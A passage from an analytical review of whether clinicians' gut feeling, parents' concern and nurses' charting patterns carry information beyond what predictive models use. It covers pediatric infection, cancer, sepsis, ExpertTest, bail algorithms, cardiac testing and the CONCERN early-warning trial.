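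The researchers describe nine children with serious infections whom doctors did not refer at the first visit, and these cases suggest that both explanations are partly true. Doctors had a gut feeling about four of the children, and in all four they had noted something they could see or hear, such as drowsiness, an unusual cry or a child who would not laugh. One doctor's working diagnosis was an asthma attack, but the child had pneumonia. Another child with pneumonia was inconsolable, sleepy and short of breath and did not laugh, but the doctor recorded no gut feeling.

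Some of the cues behind doctors' gut feeling may have misled them. Doctors were much less likely to feel that something was wrong when a child had diarrhea, presumably because they associate it with harmless stomach bugs. But diarrhea can also be an early symptom of sepsis, and Van den Bruel and colleagues argue that unexplained diarrhea in a young child should make doctors more worried.

### A rule that starts by asking the doctor

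The group had already used data from the same Flemish children to build a decision tree with four questions. The tree marks a child as possibly having a serious infection if the doctor feels that something is wrong, if the child is short of breath, if the temperature is above 39.95°C, or if the child is between 1 and 2.5 years old and has diarrhea. In the original data, it caught 97% of serious infections and cleared 87% of the other children. It is an early example of a rule that uses a human judgment as one of its inputs.

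A rule nearly always performs better on the patients used to develop it than on new ones. In *Validating a decision tree for serious infection*, Verbakel, Lemiengre and colleagues (2015) tested this one on 8,664 new illness episodes in Flanders in 2013 and 2014. In general practice, it caught all 11 serious infections among 3,147 episodes, including four that doctors had not identified at the first visit. It correctly ruled out serious infection in 77.7% of the other children, or 83.6% after the researchers adjusted the temperature threshold to 40°C. With the adjusted threshold, 17% of children tested positive, and 98% of those results were false positives.

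The decision tree caught all 11 serious infections, but with so few cases its true sensitivity could be as low as 71.5%. Verbakel and colleagues conclude that the tree can safely exclude serious infection in general practice. That is plausible for pneumonia, which eight of the 11 children had. But the study couldn't test it for sepsis or meningitis, the infections doctors most fear missing, because none of the children had either.

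The tree was less accurate in hospitals. It caught 84% of pneumonia cases in pediatric outpatient clinics and 77% in emergency departments, where it also caught only about 70% of cases of sepsis or meningitis. Changing the thresholds raised overall sensitivity to 92% at best, and more than half of the children without a serious infection then tested positive. Serious infection was about 25 times as common in the emergency departments as in general practice, and many of the children there without one were probably also ill enough to worry a doctor.

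These results reflect the tree more than gut feeling, since any of the other three questions could have caught a child whom the doctor felt fine about. Verbakel and colleagues also looked at each feature separately. In general practice, gut feeling alone had a sensitivity above 80%, so it was present in at least 9 of the 11 cases. In the hospital settings, its sensitivity was below 80%.

### Where the feeling added little

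The most serious challenge to gut feeling comes from England. Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, followed 8,394 children with a cough and a respiratory infection at 244 general practices. Doctors and nurse practitioners filled in a long form on symptoms and examination findings, then recorded whether their gut feeling was that something was wrong. Within 30 days, 78 children went into hospital with a respiratory infection and 354 came back to the practice with signs of getting worse. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, gut feeling predicted neither outcome, though it did predict antibiotic prescriptions and referrals to hospital.

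This test is more relevant than the Flemish one for comparing clinicians with models, because it shows whether the feeling adds to what somebody has written down. The form and the clinician's years of experience also predicted fairly well which children would prompt the feeling, with an AUROC of 0.82. Crackling sounds in the chest were the strongest predictor, and signs such as pale skin, fast breathing and low energy were considerably weaker. Similarly, a list of nine indicators captured most of what made Dutch nurses' worry predictive.

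The English result has limits, though. The form covered far more than a typical GP record, so a model using ordinary notes would lack much of what Turnbull and colleagues adjusted for. Clinicians were more likely to treat and to refer a child when they had the feeling, which could have prevented some of the deterioration it would otherwise have predicted. Most of the hospital admissions were for illnesses such as bronchiolitis, viral wheeze and croup, and only 1% had a discharge diagnosis of pneumonia, whereas 12 of the 21 Flemish cases were pneumonia. Gut feeling could still help clinicians spot meningitis even if it doesn't help them predict croup.

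A smaller study from Latvia, *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* (Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues, 2019), found a weak effect. It asked doctors about 162 feverish children in a Riga emergency department, 46 of whom had a serious bacterial infection. The doctors had a gut feeling about 23 of the 46 and about 19 of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3.1. The researchers call this "not significantly predictive", but their confidence interval of 1.9 to 5.1 excludes 1, so the feeling carried some information. In 21 of the 23 correct cases the doctor had also noted a standard warning sign, such as drowsiness or fast breathing, so a colleague with a checklist would probably have been alarmed too.

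The Riga doctors did better at recognizing children who were all right. They felt reassured about 44 children without a serious bacterial infection and only two with one, giving reassurance a likelihood ratio of 8.8 for the absence of such an infection. Few studies have tested reassurance, and it is harder to act on safely than concern, because sending home a seriously ill child does much more harm than an unnecessary X-ray.

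Doctors also differ in how readily they report a gut feeling. The Flemish doctors reported one for about 3% of children and the English clinicians for about 20%. Turnbull and colleagues found strong differences between individual clinicians even after accounting for the children's symptoms. A clinician who reports a gut feeling for one child in five is probably using the term for ordinary concern. A model that took gut feeling as an input would therefore have to learn how well each doctor's gut feeling predicts serious infection, and these infections are so rare that few doctors would ever supply enough cases.

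Experience does not consistently explain the differences. In England, more experienced clinicians reported the feeling more often. In Flanders, the feeling was about 5% less likely with each extra year of experience, and experienced doctors' feelings were no more accurate. In Riga, certified pediatricians did better than residents, with likelihood ratios of 4.9 and 2.4, but the intervals overlap widely.

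### Cancer in general practice

Cancer develops over months, so a GP may see the patient several times and notice a change. *Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer* (Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 12 articles, all European, and combined the results of four. In those four, the GP had a gut feeling about 3,155 patients, and 6.3% of them turned out to have cancer, compared with 1.7% of the 14,265 others. The pooled odds ratio was 4.24 (confidence interval 2.26 to 7.94). Weight loss has a similar odds ratio as a sign of lung cancer.

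The pooled figure is based on raw counts, without adjustment for symptoms. Some of the studies asked GPs whether they suspected cancer, and a GP does not need intuition to suspect it in a smoker who is coughing up blood. Friedemann Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a gut feeling is more than recognising a known alarm symptom. A model given the symptoms and smoking history might have ranked many of these patients the same way.

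GPs also look harder for cancer in the patients who worry them. In a Norwegian study in the review, GPs investigated 89.5% of the patients they had a gut feeling about and 30.6% of the others. Some cancers in the second group will have been diagnosed only after the study ended, which exaggerates the value of gut feeling.

A Danish study in the review largely avoids this bias, because GPs had already referred all its patients for investigation of possible cancer. Among patients for whom gut feeling had played a part, 24% had cancer, compared with 14% of the others. The odds ratio, 1.94, was the lowest of the four, but the comparison was also the hardest, since something else had prompted the other patients' referrals. GPs gave gut feeling less weight when the symptoms were clear. I would expect patients with clear symptoms to have more cancer, so the Danish result is better evidence for gut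 feeling than its odds ratio suggests.

The GPs in these studies described noticing a change in a patient's color, or how the patient sat or spoke. One said of a pale, "magnolia" look that "you just have to know the patient." The University of Oxford, where the reviewers work, gives the example of how someone gets up from a chair in the waiting room. Little of this information reaches a model. Friedemann Smith and colleagues note that developers build cancer risk models from coded records, which leave out the free text where a GP might have described these signs.

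Some GPs also leave their gut feelings out of referral letters because specialists have rejected referrals that lacked clinical evidence. A British report in the review suggests that GPs could use risk-prediction tools to "legitimise" urgent referrals that began as gut feelings, much as Danish nurses added points to a score so that doctors would listen. This works only if the tool picks up something in the record that supports the feeling.

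### Emergency doctors and sepsis scores

Unlike the studies above, *Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis* (Knack, Scott and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors' judgment with a machine-learning model. It covered 2,484 critically ill adults in an American emergency department and excluded patients with injuries or a self-evident diagnosis. Fifteen minutes after each patient arrived, the doctor rated the likelihood of sepsis from 0 to 100. This overall impression, which doctors call gestalt, is broader than gut feeling because it includes everything the doctor has seen, heard and read by then. A total of 275 patients (11%) left hospital with a diagnosis of sepsis.

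The doctors' ratings had an AUROC of 0.90. A statistical model that the researchers built from the clinical data available at 15 minutes reached 0.84, and four standard scores reached 0.66 or 0.67. Waiting until 60 minutes made little difference.

The standard scores were a weak comparison. Morgenstern (2024), in *Gestalt is better than decision tools for identifying sepsis*, points out that at 15 minutes only 7% of patients had enough data for one score and 2% for another. The simplest score had complete data for everyone but still reached only 0.67. Morgenstern, who admits to disliking such tools, adds that two of the scores were meant to diagnose sepsis only together with a doctor's judgment that the patient has an infection.

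The gap between 0.90 and 0.84 has several possible explanations. The doctors could see the patients and ask them questions, and they could have heard a relative mention a week of fever and coughing. They may also have interpreted the same numbers better than a fairly simple model, which the researchers had trained on 80% of the patients and tested on the rest. The study cannot separate these explanations, and it does not show that a current model with access to the notes would also do worse than doctors. COMPOSER's higher AUROC does not show that such a model would match them either, because COMPOSER was tested on a general emergency population, in which sick patients are easier to tell from well ones.

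The outcome measure probably made the doctors look more accurate in some cases and less accurate in others. A doctor who suspects sepsis early treats it and records it in the chart, which makes a discharge diagnosis of sepsis more likely. But Morgenstern suspects that several of the ten patients whom doctors had rated as unlikely to have sepsis developed it later in their stay. All ten received antibiotics in the emergency department anyway, so a low rating did not mean that the doctor had ruled sepsis out. Being asked about sepsis, which would not happen on an ordinary shift, may also have made the doctors think of it.

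### Asking parents whether the child is getting worse

In Flanders, parents' concern reached the researchers mainly through the doctor, but a hospital in Melbourne asked parents directly. In *When a parent is worried that their child is getting worse, listen!*, Mills, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe their study, published in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health*. Before each set of vital signs taken after the initial assessment, staff asked the parent or other caregiver, "Are you worried your child is getting worse?" and entered the answer in the electronic record. Over 26 months they collected almost 190,000 answers from more than 24,000 visits, and fewer than 5% were yes.

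Of the children whose caregivers voiced concern at least once, 6.9% went to intensive care, compared with 1.8% of the others. These percentages and the number of visits in each group give a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. That is far below the ratios for Flemish doctors' gut feeling or the Mayo nurses' worry, though the outcomes and patients were different.

The researchers adjusted for vital signs, age, urgency on arrival, language and several other factors. *Are You Worried Your Child Is Getting Worse?*, an appraisal on the pediatric education site Don't Forget the Bubbles, gives an odds ratio for intensive care of 4.04 before adjustment and 1.72 afterwards (confidence interval 1.40 to 2.11). Most of the raw association therefore overlapped with information the hospital already had, but some remained. Mills and colleagues report that, after adjustment, concern was more strongly associated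 with intensive care than any abnormal vital sign was.

That comparison somewhat favors the parents, because the researchers classed each vital sign only as normal or abnormal by the hospital's emergency criteria. Parents, like the Dutch nurses, may have been noticing trends that had not crossed a limit. The remaining odds ratio of 1.72 is therefore weaker evidence that parents had information missing from the full record than that they had information the thresholds missed.

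Two features of the design could also have inflated the result. Parents' worry, like nurses', could help bring about an intensive care admission, because staff responded to it by following the hospital's escalation procedures. There were too few deaths to use death as the outcome instead. Sicker children also stay longer and have more checks, which gave their parents more chances to say they were worried. Staff recorded about eight answers per visit on average, and Don't Forget the Bubbles does not list the number of times they asked among the adjustments.

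In 19% of the 1,898 visits with both a concerned caregiver and abnormal vital signs, the caregiver voiced concern before the vital signs became abnormal. The median lead was 7.3 hours, which is a long time in sepsis. In the other 81%, the vital signs became abnormal before the caregiver spoke up or at the same time.

The wording of the question matters a lot. In Riga, Urbane and colleagues asked parents whether this illness was different from or more severe than earlier ones. About two-thirds said yes, but the likelihood ratio was only 1.4. Nearly every parent who takes a feverish child to an emergency department thinks something is unusual, and some of the Riga parents answered up to two days after admission. The Melbourne question asks about a change since the last check, which a parent at the bedside is well placed to see.

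### Whose illness gets noticed

A judgment that depends on how a patient looks and behaves could easily be less reliable for some patients than for others. It is a little reassuring that Turnbull and colleagues found English clinicians had a gut feeling about similar proportions of children across ethnic groups and levels of neighborhood deprivation. But with only 78 hospital admissions, the study was too small to show whether the feeling was equally accurate in each group.

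Doctors' familiarity with their patients is a more likely source of unequal treatment. Many of the cues in the cancer review are changes in a patient's usual color, manner or pattern of visits, which doctors can notice only if they have met the patient before. Friedemann Smith and colleagues worry that shorter visits and fragmented care will reduce this familiarity. Patients who see a different GP each time would be most disadvantaged, and their referral letters would not show this.

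Parents can supply the familiarity with a child that clinicians lack, if staff listen to them. Mills and colleagues cite the death of Aishwarya Aswath, whose sepsis worsened rapidly in an emergency department waiting room, among several recent cases in which staff did not respond adequately to a family's concern. Some hospitals now let families call for an urgent review, but that favors parents confident enough to do so. Asking every parent about their concerns is fairer in principle. In Melbourne, staff translated the question when necessary, yet only 33% of eligible visits had a recorded answer, so the field would usually be blank in a model's training data.

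## Statistical tests for information the model never had

Comparing a doctor's accuracy with a model's does not show whether the doctor has information the model lacks. Emergency doctors predicted sepsis better than a statistical model did, but they could have done so without any extra information. A doctor who predicts less accurately than a model may still know something that would improve the model's predictions.

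### How a worse predictor can know more

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, illustrate this with an artificial example:

*Y* = *X* + *U* + noise

Here *Y* is the outcome, *X* is in the record, and *U* is information that only the expert sees. Given enough past cases, an algorithm learns to use *X* as its prediction of *Y*, which is the best possible prediction without *U*. The expert sees both *X* and *U* but notices only whether each is positive or negative. She counts each as +1 or −1, adds the two together, and makes some random errors.

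In the simulation, *X* was spread evenly between −2 and 2, and *U* between −1 and 1. The algorithm's average squared error was 1.33 and the expert's was 2.67. Rescaling her predictions to fit the outcomes as closely as possible reduced her error only to 1.92. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would ignore her. But her predictions contain some information about *U*, which no algorithm can extract from *X*. Subtracting the part of her prediction that comes from *X* and adding a quarter of the remainder to the algorithm's prediction would reduce the algorithm's error to about 1.21.

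With these numbers, an expert who ignored *U* would also have an average squared error of 2.67, so we can't distinguish the two experts by their accuracy, even though the second expert's predictions would not help the algorithm.

### Swapping decisions between identical patients

ExpertTest, the method that Alur and colleagues propose, can tell them apart. Its null hypothesis is that the outcome *Y* and the expert's judgment *Ŷ* are independent once the inputs are given:

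*Y* ⊥ *Ŷ* | *X*

If this is true, then among patients with identical inputs, those whom doctors consider high-risk do no worse than the others. If it is false, the doctors' judgments contain information from outside *X*. Doctors can't be doing this just by interpreting *X* better, because any interpretation of *X* alone would treat patients with identical inputs alike.

The researchers first pair patients whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible. For each pair, they swap the doctors' decisions about the two patients with a 50% chance, leaving the inputs and outcomes unchanged. They repeat these random swaps many times, counting the mistakes in each altered data set. If the doctors had no extra information, the real data should look like any of the altered data sets. The p-value is roughly the share of altered data sets with no more mistakes than the real one.

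Suppose a model receives the same inputs for two patients, and the doctor admits one and sends the other home. The admitted patient needs emergency treatment and the other recovers. Swapping the two decisions would create two mistakes. If the doctor had admitted the wrong patient, swapping would remove two mistakes. If the two decisions or the two outcomes were the same, swapping would not change the number of mistakes.

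On 100 simulated data sets built from the artificial example, ExpertTest detected the expert's private information 94% of the time. When the researchers included *U* among the inputs, leaving the expert no private information, it gave a false alarm 3% of the time.

### Emergency patients with bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with bleeding from the stomach or bowel. The doctor's judgment was the decision whether to admit the patient. The inputs were the nine items in the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard measure of these patients' risk: two blood tests, blood pressure, pulse, sex, and whether the patient had heart failure, had liver disease, had black stools or had fainted. A patient had a bad outcome if they needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and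 had to be admitted for bleeding within 30 days.

With 500 exactly matched pairs, 21 swaps made the decisions worse and 2 made them better (p below 0.001). If the doctors had known nothing beyond the nine inputs, each of those 23 swaps would have been equally likely to worsen or improve the decisions, and a split at least this favorable to the doctors would occur about once in 30,000 tries. With 1,000 pairs, the split was 42 to 2.

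Yet simple cutoffs on the score were often more accurate than the doctors:

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Share of patients with bad outcomes admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the doctors chose | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The doctors were clearly not trying to maximize accuracy in this sense, which counts an unnecessary night in hospital and sending home someone who then bleeds heavily as equally bad mistakes. The most accurate rule would have sent home 27% of the patients who had a bad outcome. ExpertTest avoids this problem because each swap that changes the number of mistakes adds or removes one of each kind, so the result doesn't depend on how much worse one kind is than the other.

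The test gives strong evidence that the doctors' decisions contained extra information, but it does not show that they contained much. The swap made no difference in 477 of the 500 pairs.

The main limit is that *X* contained only nine variables. Alur and colleagues mention blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and which the score omits. A doctor could learn about them by asking the patient, but many patients' medication lists would also show them. So the doctors' extra information may already have been in the record. The researchers checked whether doctors were simply using exact test results that the score rounds into bands. With the exact values as inputs, 1,000 pairs still split 36 to 6, although none of the pairs matched perfectly.

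A modern model that reads the whole chart, including the notes, would be a much harder test of what doctors add, but ExpertTest is poorly suited to it. With hundreds of inputs, no two patients match exactly, and imperfect matches make false positives more likely. In the researchers' analysis, the distance between paired patients shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/*d*), where *n* is the number of patients and *d* the number of inputs. Halving the distance therefore takes 2⁹, or 512, times as many patients with nine inputs, and an impossible number with a hundred. The researchers suggest an alternative, which is to train one model on the record and another on the record plus the doctor's judgment, and see which predicts better in new patients. The Dutch ward study made a similar comparison when it added nurses' observations to an early warning score.

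The outcome measure is another weakness. Urgent treatment to stop bleeding happens in hospital, so a patient who went home would count as having a bad outcome only if they died or came back. As with nurses' worry and intensive care transfers, the decision to admit may also have helped cause the outcome, since specialists may have treated some admitted patients who would have stopped bleeding anyway. Alur and colleagues argue that this problem is milder here because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on treatment, but they acknowledge that their method does not account for decisions that affect the outcome. The hospital could also be a hidden variable. If one of the three hospitals both admitted patients more freely and treated bleeding more readily, this pattern would look like private information held by its doctors.

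### Finding the cases where judgment helps

A hospital would also want to know which patients benefit from a doctor's opinion. Pairing patients with identical inputs helps little with this, because most combinations of inputs are shared by only a few patients. Among 2,893 of the bleeding patients, there were 669 different combinations of the nine inputs.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, therefore group patients whom no model in a chosen family can usefully tell apart, even if their records differ. Within each group, the covariance between a model's prediction *f*(*X*) and the outcome *Y* must lie between −α and α for every model *f* in the family, where α is a small number. (Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together.) If the doctors' judgments *Ŷ* still vary with the outcome inside such a group, the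 doctors are adding something that those models can't. They prove that, within the group, a simple regression on the doctor's judgment has a lower average squared error than any model in the family, by at least 4 × Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*)² − 2α. A covariance of 0.05, for example, guarantees a reduction of at least 0.01 − 2α.

They tried this on the bleeding patients, using the family of decision trees of at most three yes-or-no questions about the nine inputs and the score, and got seven groups. In the 724 patients they had set aside for testing, doctors' decisions were still correlated with outcomes inside the groups, most clearly in one of them. But using the doctors' decisions in every group reduced the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance.

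Using doctors' judgment selectively looked more promising. One policy left the decision to the doctor only in the group where doctors added most, and automatically admitted or discharged everyone in each of the other groups. It made 86% of decisions without a doctor. It admitted 97.4% of the patients who had bad outcomes. It also admitted 53.6% of those who did not, compared with 77.0% for the doctors. Alur and colleagues caution that guidelines expect an automatic rule to catch at least 99% of the patients at risk, so this policy may not be safe enough to use. These figures probably also overstate its performance, because the researchers compared it with the other possible policies, 2,187 in all, on the same 724 patients.

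A second follow-up, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024), compared three radiologists with eight leading models on 500 chest X-rays. The task was to spot atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, and the majority view of five other radiologists counted as the truth. Overall, the radiologists and the models did about equally well. But for the 148 patients, nearly 30%, for whom all eight models said yes, the radiologists did better on the study's measure, a correlation between answers and truth. They correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of the patients in this group who did not have the condition.

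This advantage is smaller than it sounds. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had atelectasis, so answering yes for every patient was right 106 times. The radiologists missed some real cases, so two of them were right 107 times and the third 97 times. The correlation measure gives zero to anyone who always answers yes, however often that is correct.

The radiologists and the models both saw only the image, so the X-ray result isn't evidence of unrecorded context either. A better model could learn to read the image as the radiologists do. A radiologist may also agree with other radiologists more easily than a model does.

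### Broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in a 1954 book that simple statistical formulas usually predict at least as well as expert clinicians. Alur and colleagues quote his later remark that the evidence on this is unusually uniform. But Meehl also described a case where the clinician should ignore the formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the movies on Friday, and it is nearly always right. This Friday, he has a broken leg. The formula has no input for broken legs, so anyone who knows about the leg can predict better.

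In a 1989 review, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust gave the standard reply that people who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions to it. In the few studies then available, clinicians who saw the formula's prediction and were free to disregard it did worse than if they had always followed it.

A person with real private information can still lower overall accuracy. Suppose a formula is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and 20 of its 100 errors are broken legs. A clinician gains 20 correct predictions by spotting all the broken legs, but she also overrules the formula in 50 other cases, on hunches that are no better than chance. The formula was right in about 46 of those, so she loses 46 correct predictions and gains 4. She ends up with 878 correct predictions, 22 fewer than the formula. Just 24 such hunches would have canceled out the gain from the broken legs. The same can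 happen when judges overrule a risk score. Given enough cases, ExpertTest would still detect this clinician's private information, so a positive result does not justify giving her the final say.

A broken leg is a good reason to depart from a formula because it is unmistakable and its effect is obvious. The missing meal tray in the insulin example is similar. An impression that a patient is "not looking right" is usually less clear, so the value of acting on it depends on how often the person who reports it has been correct and how serious a mistake would be. The arithmetic above treats all errors as equally bad, but an unnecessary visit from a rapid response team is much less serious than a missed deterioration, so a nurse can be right to call even if most such concerns turn out to be unfounded.

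### Outcomes that exist only for some cases

Researchers who study past decisions often can't observe the outcomes for everyone affected. For example, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. Researchers can find out whether released defendants missed court or committed new crimes, but they can't know what jailed defendants would have done if released. This is called the selective-labels problem because the outcomes, or labels, from which a model learns exist only for those whom someone chose to release or test.

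Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. The judge jails the 50 who seem dangerous in court, and 5 of the 50 who are released commit a crime. A model trained on the released defendants will estimate a 10% risk for everyone with this file. If the judge's impressions were worthless, that estimate is correct. If they were accurate, the jailed defendants might have had a 40% risk, and releasing everyone would lead to 25 crimes instead of the 10 the model predicts. The data on released defendants fit both possibilities equally well.

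Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, partly solved this problem for New York City. Some judges there release more defendants than others, and cases reach them more or less at random. The researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and let an algorithm choose which of them to jail, starting with the riskiest, until the release rate matched that of a stricter judge. Everyone in this pool had been released, so the outcomes were known. The algorithm's choices led to less crime than the stricter judges' choices did. In a broader simulation, which also had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. ("Crime" here includes failing to appear in court.)

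Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an algorithm to imitate the judges using only the case files, and it chose better than the judges did. So whatever made judges depart from their usual pattern, such as their mood or a defendant's appearance, made their decisions worse on balance, and any private information they had was mostly noise.

Some judges may not be like this. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports a later estimate by Ashesh Rambachan, also for New York City, that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Others may still predict it well. Findings about bail also may not apply to clinicians. A defendant's manner in a short hearing has no obvious connection with whether he will return to court in three months, whereas gray skin is a direct effect of poor circulation.

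### Testing for heart attacks

The closest medical counterpart gives a more mixed picture. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) studied 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital. Doctors chose to test for a blocked coronary artery in 2.9% of visits, using a treadmill test or a tube threaded into the heart's arteries. The researchers trained a model to predict the test results from 16,405 variables available when the patient arrived, then applied it to visits not used in training.

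Selective labels were a serious problem at first. Taken at face value, the model's predictions implied that testing the high-risk patients whom doctors had left untested would find 2,738 more blockages, ten times the 266 that doctors had found in the same sample. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible. Doctors had seen the patients and their electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), but the model had not. When they added the ECGs for patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients, including all of the untested patients at highest risk. The doctors therefore had useful information that the model lacked, although ECGs are recorded, so a model can use them too.

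The researchers checked whether the doctors had been right not to test by looking at what happened to the untested patients. Guidelines recommend considering a test when the chance of a serious heart problem or death within 30 days is 2% or more. Among untested patients in the top fifth of predicted risk, 8.3% had such an event, but the rate should have been low if doctors had known that these patients were safe.

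Doctors seem to have overlooked the risk, rather than recognizing it and judging the patients too frail to treat. A doctor who suspects a heart attack orders an ECG even for a frail patient, because it is cheap and harmless. But among high-risk patients who received neither a test nor an ECG, 4.3% had an event.

The strongest evidence comes from differences between shifts. Patients seen by some triage teams were more likely to be tested than those seen by others, and a patient's team depended mostly on when they arrived. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts with the most testing were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to die over the next year than those who arrived during the shifts with the least, a reduction of roughly a third. Across all patients, extra testing made no detectable difference. This comparison does not require guessing the missing test results, but it assumes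 that the shifts did not differ in other ways that affect survival.

Doctors also tested many patients who stood to gain little. About 62% of tests exceeded $150,000 per year of life gained, a common cutoff for good value.

Doctors can evidently have private information and still use poor judgment. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that a model with 49 variables best predicted whom doctors would test, while a model with 224 best predicted the test results. Doctors gave roughly the right weight to most of the 49 but seemed to neglect many weaker signs that were useful in combination. They also relied too heavily on chest pain, the textbook symptom, and tested patients with it more often than their risk justified.

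## Nurses' worry as it shows in the record, and what AI-written records do to it

A doctor who suspects a heart attack orders an ECG, so the order is a sign of suspicion whatever the ECG shows. Nurses leave similar signs throughout a shift. A worried nurse takes a patient's blood pressure more often and at unusual hours, and adds comments that no form requires. Such a pattern is a documentation trace, which comes from what staff do rather than from the values they record. A model that receives the trace can benefit from what a nurse noticed at the bedside, even if she never put it into words.

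### How worry gets into the chart

Hospital nurses record most of what they measure in flowsheets, which are large grids of fields in the electronic record. In their advice to developers, Rossetti and colleagues note that nurses make about one entry a minute on average. Hospital policy requires much of this charting whether the patient is well or sick. In her slides, Rossetti treats required charting as noise and looks for the signal in what nurses vary from patient to patient. The advice to developers mostly lists things not to assume, but it does say developers can assume that a nurse who takes the time to record something optional probably had a good reason.

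Rossetti (2024), in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, gives two examples. In one, a nurse checks a patient's vital signs every two hours although ward policy asks for every six. In the other, a nurse withholds a scheduled dose of metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, because the patient's heart rate is around 60, down from its usual 90 or so. A score with fixed limits would not flag a rate of 60, but the nurse knows the patient's baseline, and the missing dose in the record reflects her judgment.

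Comments on oxygen readings are informative for a similar reason. If a nurse keeps turning up the oxygen, the patient's saturation can stay normal while the patient gets worse. Nurses add comments to point this out to doctors, according to Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021), in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*. Breathing rate is also useful because it is the only vital sign that nurses still measure by hand in patients who are not on a ventilator, so each measurement reflects a nurse's decision to take it.

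The hour at which a measurement is taken matters too. In *How AI Uses Nurses' Expertise to Detect Patient Deterioration Earlier in Hospitals*, Casey (2025) interviewed David Albers, one of the developers of the CONCERN early warning system. Albers recalled that the team was surprised by how much they could predict just from knowing that a measurement had been taken at a certain time, such as a white blood cell count at 2 a.m.

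### From charting to a colored flag

CONCERN stands for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs (registered nurses). The version that Rossetti and colleagues described in 2021 counted 15 kinds of entry over the previous 12 hours. Five were measurements of individual vital signs, and five were comments on those signs. The other five were all five signs measured together, only one sign measured, an as-needed drug given, a scheduled drug withheld, and a nursing note written. The model counted each kind separately at common and uncommon hours, which made 30 inputs. It ignored the measured values, so a dangerously low blood pressure counted the same as a normal one.

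Another 21 inputs recorded whether nurses' notes mentioned topics such as chest pain, an abnormal mental state or general concern. Four more gave the month, the day of the week, the hour and how long the patient had been in the hospital. The flag therefore depends on more than nurses' behavior. When a nurse writes that a patient is confused, for example, the note contains a symptom that any model with access to notes could use.

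The team trained the version tested in the trial on 217,166 hospital stays from 2015 to 2019, using gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Every hour, the system uses the last 24 hours of a patient's data to estimate the risk of deterioration in the next 24. It combines several models, choosing those that suit the patient's situation, such as being five hours into an intensive care stay on a Friday night.

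Doctors and nurses see the result as a colored icon in their patient list, with no alarm to interrupt them. In the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021) define green as low risk, yellow as higher risk without active signs of deterioration, and red as showing such signs. The researchers expected yellow to be the most useful, because staff usually know already that a red patient is in trouble. They set the system to limit how many patients get each color, but the protocol gives inconsistent limits, with 2% to 3% red and 20% to 25% yellow in one passage and 2% red and 10% yellow in another. Double-clicking the icon shows which factors produced the color and how it has changed over up to 72 hours.

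In the 2021 analysis of past records, which compared likelihood ratios, a red flag from CONCERN was about as informative about an event 48 hours later as a high score on NEWS, the British vital-sign score, was about an event 6 hours later. Press coverage often says that CONCERN detects deterioration 42 hours earlier than other scores. That figure is the difference between 48 and 6 hours, and it does not mean that the flag turns red 42 hours before NEWS rises in the same patient.

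The same analysis offers better evidence that charting adds information beyond vital signs. The researchers put CONCERN, NEWS and the similar Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) into one statistical model. A red CONCERN flag was associated with 6.69 times the rate of events seen with a green one. A high score was associated with a rate 1.59 times higher on NEWS and 1.74 times higher on MEWS. But the events included rapid response calls and unplanned transfers to intensive care, which worried nurses help to bring about, so CONCERN may partly have been predicting what the nurse would do next.

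### A randomized trial of the flags

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) counted deaths, which are a better test, in 74 units at four hospitals in the northeastern United States. The study was later published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 37 units to display the flags and 37 to continue usual care. Each of the two health systems took part for a year, between October 2020 and October 2022. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays.

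| First event in the stay | CONCERN units | Usual-care units | Adjusted hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.644 |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 | 128 | 0.843 |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.925 |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.249 |
| Discharge alive | 30,754 | 25,521 | 1.107 |
| Total | 33,024 | 27,869 | |

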